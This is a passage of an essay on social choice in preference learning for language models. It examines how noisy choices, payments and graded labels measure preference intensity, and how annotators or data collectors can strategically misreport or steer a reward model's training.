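CDPO did better on pairs that people or Claude considered important and worse on style, but it didn't get more pairs right overall. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, it won 55% more battles, but that is only about two extra wins per hundred, and Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for it. On the benchmarks in the last three rows, which test knowledge and reasoning, the methods score about the same.

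The results also depend heavily on how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference policy. With a penalty a tenth as strong, CDPO's score in the first row rose to 65.0% and DPO's fell to 50.0%. With a penalty 2.5 times as strong, both scored 34.0%. CDPO scored at least as well as DPO at all three settings, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

### A spelling slip and a medical error

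Whitfill and Slocum's best argument against inferring the strength of people's preferences from the noise in their choices is an example with two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the responses differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. People would choose the better response almost every time in both pairs, although the medical error matters far more.

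Suppose β = 4.6, the medical error is worth the largest possible gap of 1, and the spelling slip is worth 0.02. Bradley–Terry then predicts that people choose the correctly spelled response 52% of the time. If they choose it 99% of the time, the model assigns the spelling slip a gap of 1. The error rate in this example measures how easy it is to see which response is better, not how much the difference matters.

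The opposite mistake is possible too. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". A fluent answer with a subtle but serious error may win half its comparisons because few people notice the error. In Xing's model, the log odds of a choice equal the true gap multiplied by the attention the pair receives, plus a default tendency to favour one answer. Xing proves that choice frequencies alone can't separate the gap, the attention and the default, because any set of gaps fits the data if the defaults are free to vary.

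Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. People choose A over B and A over C 60% of the time, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because that difference is easier to see. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first because B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%.

Xing also found cycles in Chatbot Arena votes that are too large to be sampling error and that no single score per chatbot can explain. Uneven attention would cause such cycles, but so would differences in taste between users, so we can't tell from the cycles alone which one caused them.

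Whitfill and Slocum offer two statistical arguments, both weaker than the spelling example. First, they report that the payments in their dataset are more peaked than a logistic distribution and have thinner tails, which they take as evidence against Bradley–Terry. But under Bradley–Terry, only the noise on a single pair has to be logistic. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the model by giving each annotator a random bias towards each response, drawn from a Gumbel distribution with the same scale for everyone. The difference between two such independent biases is logistic. The model does not restrict how the true gaps vary between pairs. If every pair in a dataset had a gap of exactly 1, error-free payments would all be the same, but choices could still follow Bradley–Terry perfectly.

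Second, the model trained on payments had a 55.92% lower mean squared error on held-out payments than the model trained on choices. Whitfill and Slocum argue that the errors would have been similar if the payments added only noise. But a model trained on payments learns their typical size, which lowers its error even if the amounts are unrelated to importance.

Suppose annotators always choose the better response but enter $1 or $3 at random. A model trained on payments predicts $2 for every pair, and its mean squared error is 1. A model trained on choices might identify the better response in every pair but predict a gap of $3 each time, which gives an error of 2. The first model's error is 50% lower, even though the amounts contain no information about intensity. Whitfill and Slocum rescale the payments to match the spread that Bradley–Terry implies, which reduces this problem but may not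 eliminate it. The three-prompt experiment avoids it.

### Careful annotators and intense ones

Even if noise did track importance within one person, comparing people would require a further assumption, because choices depend only on the product of β and the utility gap. Someone with β = 9.2 and a gap of 0.5 picks the better answer 99% of the time, and so does someone with β = 4.6 and a gap of 1. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes the same point about reward weights and choice temperature, and separates them by assuming that each person's weights add up to 1, which fixes the scale.

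Giving everyone the same β can therefore lead to the wrong choice. Suppose half the annotators are careful (β = 9.2) and prefer A by 0.2, while the other half are careless (β = 2.3) and prefer B by 0.3.

| | Careful half picks A | Careless half picks A | Win rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual β (9.2 and 2.3) | 86.3% | 33.4% | 59.8% |
| If β were 4.6 for everyone | 71.5% | 20.1% | 45.8% |

B's average utility is higher by 0.05, but A wins. Asking everyone the same question a thousand times wouldn't help. A developer who assumed β = 4.6 would infer gaps of 0.4 and 0.15 and become more confident in the wrong answer.

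The distortion guarantee for maximal lotteries also weakens when β varies across annotators. Gölz and colleagues' proof still works, but the steeper line must use the largest β and the shallower line the smallest. With β between 2.3 and 9.2, the bound rises from 2.34 to about 5.6. As the smallest β approaches zero, the bound grows without limit, because the people who click at random may be the ones who care most.

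Some methods do estimate each annotator's reliability. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate β for each worker and one reward for each item. It resolves the same ambiguity of scale by fixing the overall size of the rewards. The method can tell workers apart only because it assumes they all share the same rewards, so any difference in consistency must come from carelessness. If it were applied to people with different tastes, it would treat an indifferent person as a spammer. It would also give someone with the opposite taste a negative β, which would count their votes in reverse.

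### Just-noticeable differences

One response is to choose a unit of utility that removes the problem. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest difference a person can notice as the common unit. *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) gives this proposal a modern foundation. Psychologists usually call a difference noticeable if people identify it correctly at least 75% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the smallest noticeable difference is then a utility gap of ln(3)/β, or about 0.24 at β = 4.6. Measuring utility in noticeable differences therefore means multiplying it by β, up to a constant. Someone who accepts Edgeworth's unit has no shared-β problem, because they want to add up the product of β and utility, which can be estimated from choices.

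Argenziano and Gilboa derive the rule from a consistency axiom. If a change affects only one person's goods, society should prefer it exactly when that person noticeably prefers it. One noticeable difference then counts equally for society no matter who experiences it, and each person's utility is weighted in inverse proportion to their threshold.

They defend the result with common intuitions. A disabled person notices every extra 100 metres from a parking space, while others may not. A $100 gift makes fewer noticeable differences to a rich person than to a poor one.

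These intuitions don't carry over well to annotation. In the example above, the careful half's gap of 0.2 is about 1.7 noticeable differences and the careless half's gap of 0.3 is only about 0.6, so A should win by this measure. But an annotator's β may depend on training, pay or how late it is in a shift, so a tired annotator would lose influence without caring any less about the answers. Noticeable differences are a defensible unit when they reflect how much something affects a person's life, but much less so when they reflect how closely the person read two paragraphs.

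### Comparing people's money

Payments, like mistakes, don't measure utility in a unit that is the same for every annotator. If an extra dollar is worth 0.01 units of utility to a rich annotator and 0.05 to a poor one, a utility gap of 0.5 between two answers is worth $50 to the first and $10 to the second.

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) call people's utilities comparable if some good can serve as a common unit, meaning that adding a given amount of it raises everyone's utility by the same number, whatever else they have. Money meets this condition only if its value to a person doesn't change with their wealth. They see limited justification for comparing people's money values in general, and note that the economist Paul Samuelson called adding them up a "perversion". Sometimes several units qualify and lead to different collective choices, so choosing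 between them needs a separate argument.

Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility is linear in money and divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. This removes the effect of wealth, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care overall. A labeller who enters $1, $2 and $3 gets the same values as one who enters $10, $20 and $30. As with unit-sum utilities, this scaling gives everyone roughly equal influence. Equal influence is reasonable when labellers stand in for one developer, because the aim is then only to put their answers on one scale. A developer who wanted to maximise average utility across users would need an ethical argument for equal influence.

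The rescaling makes the lack of real payments less of a problem, because it cancels the error when people overstate every amount by the same factor. It doesn't cancel errors that depend on the kind of answer, or deliberate exaggeration of particular amounts.

### Marking the large gaps in a ranking

A much simpler request is to mark where in a ranking a person's preference drops sharply. In *Voting with Intensive Preferences*, Kahng, Latifian and Shah study rankings in which a voter can mark the gap between two neighbouring options if the lower one is worth at most α times as much as the higher one, so at most half as much when α = ½. They assume that reports are accurate and that each person's utilities add up to 1.

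Marks can greatly reduce distortion on particular ballots. In a version of Boutilier and colleagues' example, √m equal groups each have a different favourite, and one group marks every gap in its rankings while the others mark none. With α = ½, the marks imply that each member of the marking group gets at least half of their total utility from the group's favourite. Electing that favourite therefore has a distortion of at most 4, however many options there are. The earlier limit of order √m still applies to a rule that ignores the marks, and with 10,000 options its distortion is at least 50 for some choice of marking group. Kahng and colleagues call the loss from ignoring the marks the price of ignorance, and it is of order √m for any fixed α below 1.

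The worst case over all ballots doesn't improve, since voters may leave every gap unmarked. Requiring voters to mark every gap that qualifies would make an unmarked gap informative too, but Kahng and colleagues prove that randomised rules would still have a distortion of order √m, whatever α the designer chooses. A mark or its absence shows only which side of a threshold a ratio falls on. If α is close to 1, a marked gap may be tiny, and if α is close to 0, an unmarked gap may be huge. For deterministic rules, they leave open whether compulsory marks can improve on order m².

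The guarantee improves if every voter has a clear favourite. With ten options, the proven bound for plurality falls from 55 to about 3.5 if everyone values their first choice at least ten times as much as any other. Plurality doesn't use the marks for how much better an answer is, so this gain comes from assuming that voters have clear favourites and doesn't require collecting the marks.

### Graded labels in reward training

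Many preference datasets already record intensity in coarse grades, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". When training Llama 2, Meta required a larger reward gap for stronger preferences, while the HelpSteer2 project gave those preferences more weight in the loss. Another method turns each grade into a target probability, such as 95% for "significantly better" and 65% for the weakest preference.

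In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that someone has to choose these numbers by hand. They instead treat each grade as an interval of the reward gap and learn the boundaries from the data. On a common benchmark, a Llama model with eight billion parameters made 35% fewer errors when trained this way than when trained on binary labels (282 against 433). The reward gap on its errors was also 87% smaller on average, but this is hard to interpret because their method penalises large boundaries and so probably keeps all rewards on a smaller scale.

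The comparison between ways of using grades is less clear. Across three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks, the best version of the new method had the highest average score in 7 of 12 cases, and simpler methods won most of the others. The new method also uses the same boundaries for all annotators. If everyone's labels shift by one grade, the learned boundaries adjust and performance barely changes. But if annotators mean different things by "slightly better", the method cannot detect the difference, which is another form of the shared-β problem.

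The simplest way to grade preferences is to allow ties. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) extend Bradley–Terry with a threshold that the reward gap between two answers must exceed before a preference becomes likely, much like a just-noticeable difference. They report that their method models preferences better than DPO on two language models. But their ties were pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored as equal in quality, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would use a "tie" button.

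*ResponseRank* tests both stated strength and choice frequencies on a dataset in which four people judged each pair and said whether their preference was slight or clear. Because annotators may use the scale differently, the method compares stated strengths only within one annotator's labels. Using stated strength raised accuracy on a benchmark by 0.6 percentage points over a Bradley–Terry fit, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators instead raised it by 3.0 points.

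This favours choice frequencies as a practical training signal. But the benchmark tests whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, and agreement may help simply because it identifies the most reliable labels. Agreement also doesn't show that one answer is much better, since four people would agree even if the only difference were an obvious spelling mistake.

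## Annotators who misreport to get their way

An annotator can know exactly which answer they prefer and still gain by reporting something else. So the accuracy of reports depends partly on how the aggregation rule uses them. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get an outcome they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

### Misstating an accurate ranking

In the colour example, red wins under Borda with 7 pairwise wins against 6 for blue, although three of the five people rank blue first, red second and green third. If one blue supporter falsely ranks green above red, red loses a win and ties with blue. If a second does the same, blue wins. A fitted reward model with unrestricted scores ranks answers as Borda does, so the same lie works there. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes this point about RLHF in general and credits it to Siththaranjan and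 colleagues.

Changing the rule doesn't remove the problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that any strategyproof deterministic rule that can elect any of three or more options is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. Gibbard then extended the result to rules that use chance. If such a rule is strategyproof, it must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on a single voter's ballot or chooses between only two fixed options. If it must also elect any option that everyone ranks first, it must be a random dictatorship.

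Majority voting between two options is strategyproof when people know their preferences, because a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less.

### Consistency that passes for intensity

Noisy choice makes manipulation possible even with two options. In the 60/40 example with β = 4.6, B wins only because members of the majority, who mildly prefer A, often pick B by mistake. They could make A win by picking it every time.

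| Who always picks the option they prefer | Win rate of A |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 37.4% |
| The minority only | 36.8% |
| The majority only | 60.6% |
| Everyone | 60.0% |

A now wins, although B's average utility is higher by 0.30. A would tie with B if only about 54% of the majority exaggerated. The minority can hardly counter this by exaggerating too, because its members already pick B more than 98% of the time.

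Annotators in this example always pick the option they prefer, so each label is accurate. They misreport only by making too few mistakes. This strategy helps them whatever anyone else does, which makes it easier than the one in the colour example, where blue's supporters had to know that red was the rival to beat.

If everyone does it, the data become accurate ordinal comparisons, and maximal lotteries lose their guarantee of 2.34.

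How easily people could do this depends on why they make mistakes. Someone who picks B by accident can take more care. If they can't tell which answer suits them better, trying harder won't make them consistent, but an organiser could tell them what to pick. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, offer some indirect evidence that reporting habits can change while preferences stay the same. They trained people to follow a particular preference model, showed them the quantities it uses, or reworded the question, and each kind of intervention had a significant effect for at least one model. They wanted better data and didn't test whether people would exaggerate for their own benefit.

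Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove a result that isolates the effect of noise. They assume linear utilities and a model that decides between pairs of answers drawn from the same distribution as the training pairs, choosing each answer with its fitted probability. Pooled RLHF then gives every person the same expected welfare as a simple lottery: for each pair, draw an annotator at random and copy their choice. If annotators make no mistakes, this is strategyproof, because a vote moves the lottery towards the answer it names. If honest annotators do make mistakes, those who make fewer than their true preferences imply get more of what they want. (The colour example escapes this result because the developer there deploys only the top-scoring answer.)

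The strategyproof rules that Wojtowicz and colleagues construct prevent exaggeration by "reducing preference information to directional votes on each query", which discards intensity. The worst-case loss is unbounded, again because a majority with weak preferences may outvote a minority with very strong ones. But that pattern didn't arise in data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, so random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare there. This is encouraging, but Wojtowicz and colleagues measured intensity by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, so an annotator who was merely careful would have appeared to have strong preferences.

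### Answering from a false preference vector

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed treatment of strategic annotators. It considers k annotators, each with a reward that is linear in an answer's d features. Each annotator labels n fixed pairs of answers. Honest annotators make Bradley–Terry choices using their true feature weights, while strategic ones pick a false weight vector and use that instead. Annotators care about the answers the trained model gives, and the developer wants to maximise their average reward.

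A strategy is a choice of how to answer in general, not a decision about each label. Honest annotators sometimes pick the worse answer by mistake, and if a strategy could change individual labels after the fact, an annotator who corrected such a mistake would count as a manipulator. To keep manipulation separate from this kind of correction, Kleine Buening and colleagues compare the honest distribution of answers with a false one.

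I think the two are harder to separate than this suggests. In the 60/40 example, a majority member who corrected every slip would always pick A, just as someone with a very long weight vector would. The definition therefore still allows exaggeration by consistency, as a vector that points in the true direction but is too long. It leaves out any pattern of answers that no single vector would produce, such as a deliberate cycle.

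### What one annotator can do

The simplest example has two annotators and two answers. Answer a has features (0.5, 0.5) and answer b has (0.75, 0). Annotator 1 has weights (1, 0) and annotator 2 has (0, 1). If both report honestly, a developer who estimates their weights and maximises the average reward chooses a, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. Annotator 1 can do better by answering as if their weights were (1, −1), feigning a dislike of the second feature. The developer then estimates a total reward of 0.5 for a and 0.75 for b, and chooses b, which is worth 0.75 to annotator 1 and nothing to annotator 2.

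MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator, fails in a similar way. If annotator 2's weights are (0.5, 0.5), the same lie makes *a* look worthless to annotator 1, so the method switches to *b*.

One annotator can also destroy almost all of the achievable reward. Suppose ten of 11 annotators value answer a at about 0.1 each. The eleventh gets nothing from a and 0.01 from b, which is worthless to everyone else. Answer b also has a large amount of a feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh pretends to care intensely about this feature, b appears to be worth slightly more than a's total of 1. The developer then chooses b, and the total reward falls from about 1 to 0.01.

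This second example works only if the liar can report a vector ten times as long as anyone else's, which under Bradley–Terry means answering far more consistently. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length would block this lie, but not the one in the first example. Annotator 1's false vector, scaled to length 1, still makes b look better, by 0.53 to 0.5.

### The price of strategyproofness

A developer could use a strategyproof method, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any such method achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, or 1% with 100 annotators.

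The proof turns elections into training problems. Each option is a pure feature, and each annotator values their first choice at 1, their second at almost 1 and the rest at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then be a strategyproof voting rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem a deterministic method must be a dictatorship or be limited to two options. If it is a dictatorship, the dictator's favourite could be everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice could be everyone else's favourite. With k annotators, the dictator's favourite would then have a total value of about 1, and the second choice about k.

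In the proof for methods that use chance, each annotator has a different favourite, but all share the same second choice, which is worth almost 1 to everyone. Random dictatorship never elects this second choice. Rules limited to two fixed options can seldom elect it, because it could be any of many options and is rarely one of those two.

This result requires more features than annotators. Ge and colleagues' uniform projection rule ignores all reports, so nobody can manipulate it, and under their assumptions it loses at most a factor of d, the number of features. With 1,000 annotators and 16 features, a randomised method can therefore prevent manipulation while losing at most a factor of 16 rather than 1,000, though that is still a large loss.

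### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by restricting the problem. They assume that the average feature vectors a model can achieve form a box, so that training can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry reward to each annotator's labels. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate.)
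2. Around each estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the vector the annotator answered from.
3. For every way of picking one vector from each region, take the median weight on each feature.
4. Choose the policy with the best worst-case reward over all these medians.

With unlimited data, the regions shrink to points and the algorithm is exactly strategyproof. Because of the box, the policy pushes each feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative. An annotator who wants more of a feature gains nothing by reporting a larger positive weight, since this can't change the sign of the median, and reporting a negative weight could only hurt them. Pretending to dislike a feature also stops working, because giving up one feature no longer gets the annotator more of another. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* describes the same contrast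 for a single number, where people can manipulate a mean by exaggerating, but not a median.

With limited data, the most an annotator can gain by misreporting is proportional to √(d/n), so halving this bound takes four times as many labels from each annotator. The bound also depends on how well the annotator's comparisons cover every policy the model might adopt, because a misreport could lead training to any of them. Performance guarantees usually require coverage of only the best policy. Annotators still have a small incentive to exaggerate, because someone with a slight preference may want to keep it from being estimated with the wrong sign. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their welfare bound still holds if annotators exaggerate in this way.

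The welfare bound is harder to accept. It has a term proportional to √(d/k) that is supposed to cover the difference between the median and the mean, and that vanishes as annotators are added. But the median of a large sample approaches the population's median, which may be far from its mean. The 60/40 example can be written with one feature, where a positive weight favours A. Three of every five annotators have a weight of 0.1 and two have −0.9. The mean is −0.30 and the median is 0.1 however many annotators there are, so the algorithm chooses A and loses the full 0.30.

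In the March 2025 version of the paper, the lemma behind this term requires only that extreme weights be rare. The 60/40 population meets that condition, but the lemma is false for it. The argument works if tastes are symmetric around their mean, an assumption the sign estimator also relies on. The published abstract still states that the algorithm converges to the optimal policy as annotators and samples increase.

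In the 60/40 example, the majority gains nothing by exaggerating under the median, because the median already gives it the result it wants. But the developer loses information about how strongly annotators hold their preferences, which is what made exaggerating worthwhile.

The second term in the bound is proportional to k√(d/n), where k is the number of annotators, d is the number of features, and n is the number of labels from each annotator. Ignoring constants, reducing it to 0.1 with 16 features takes 40,000 labels each from five annotators, or 16 million each from 100. The true error may be much smaller, but the March 2025 version has no experiments that test this. A site whose users vote fewer than three times each couldn't fit a separate reward for each user.

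### Contractors, users and organised groups

A paid contractor usually has more to gain from finishing quickly than from changing the opinions the model expresses. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan therefore treat effort and truthfulness as separate parts of an annotator's strategy. Payments can address both. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older payment schemes that elicit honest subjective answers even when nobody can check them. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical. They suggest that annotators might misreport to reinforce narratives they favour, but present this as a possibility, not a documented case.

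One person in a large pool also has little influence. Among 1,000 annotators in the 60/40 example, a single majority member who becomes perfectly consistent raises A's win rate by about 0.04 percentage points. To put A ahead, 326 majority members would have to do this.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much bad data a reward model can tolerate. The researchers swapped randomly chosen labels in a public preference dataset, and it took 16% of the labels to halve a small model's average reward margin and 33% to halve a larger model's. Random swaps are a poor model of strategic misreporting, though, because a group that cared about one political question could misreport only on that question. Its false labels might be a small share of the whole dataset but most of the labels on that question.

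Users have more reason to misreport than contractors, since they live with the result, and developers have less control over who they are. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference data as coming from both paid work and consumer use, with few tools for outsiders to audit it. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes filtering unvetted users by showing them answers from two models, one known to be better, and trusting users more if they tend to prefer the better model's answers. This should catch careless users, but someone who answers sensibly about cooking and misreports about immigration would probably pass. A filter that favours consistency would also give extra weight to people who exaggerate their preferences by answering consistently.

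Organised groups are the most serious case, because their members can shift win rates together and strategyproofness protects only against individuals. Even the median rule is open to vote trading. Suppose three annotators each give a weight of 1 to a different one of three features and −0.1 to the other two. Every median is −0.1, so the model minimises all three features. If each feature ranges from −1 to 1, every annotator gets −0.8. If they all agree to report positive weights on everything, every annotator gets 0.8, because the lie restores information about intensity that the median discards. If only two of them colluded, they would gain but leave the third worse off.

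The closest experimental evidence comes from other kinds of systems. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), groups coordinated their data to steer language-model classifiers and recommender systems. Some groups reached their goal when acting alone, but a second group acting at the same time could reduce the first group's effect by up to 75%. Rival campaigns may therefore partly cancel out, but a developer can't count on both sides being equally organised.

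The person who assigns questions to annotators may have more influence than any annotator. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) studies a collector who steers a model only by choosing who judges what, while everyone answers honestly and the training procedure stays fixed. Suppose one participant is strict about health and lenient about politics, another is the reverse, and each judges one response. If the collector gives each participant the topic they are strict about, the model learns to be strict on both topics. Swapping the assignments makes it lenient on both. Each participant contributes one honest judgement either way, so checking that everyone took part equally would not reveal the steering.
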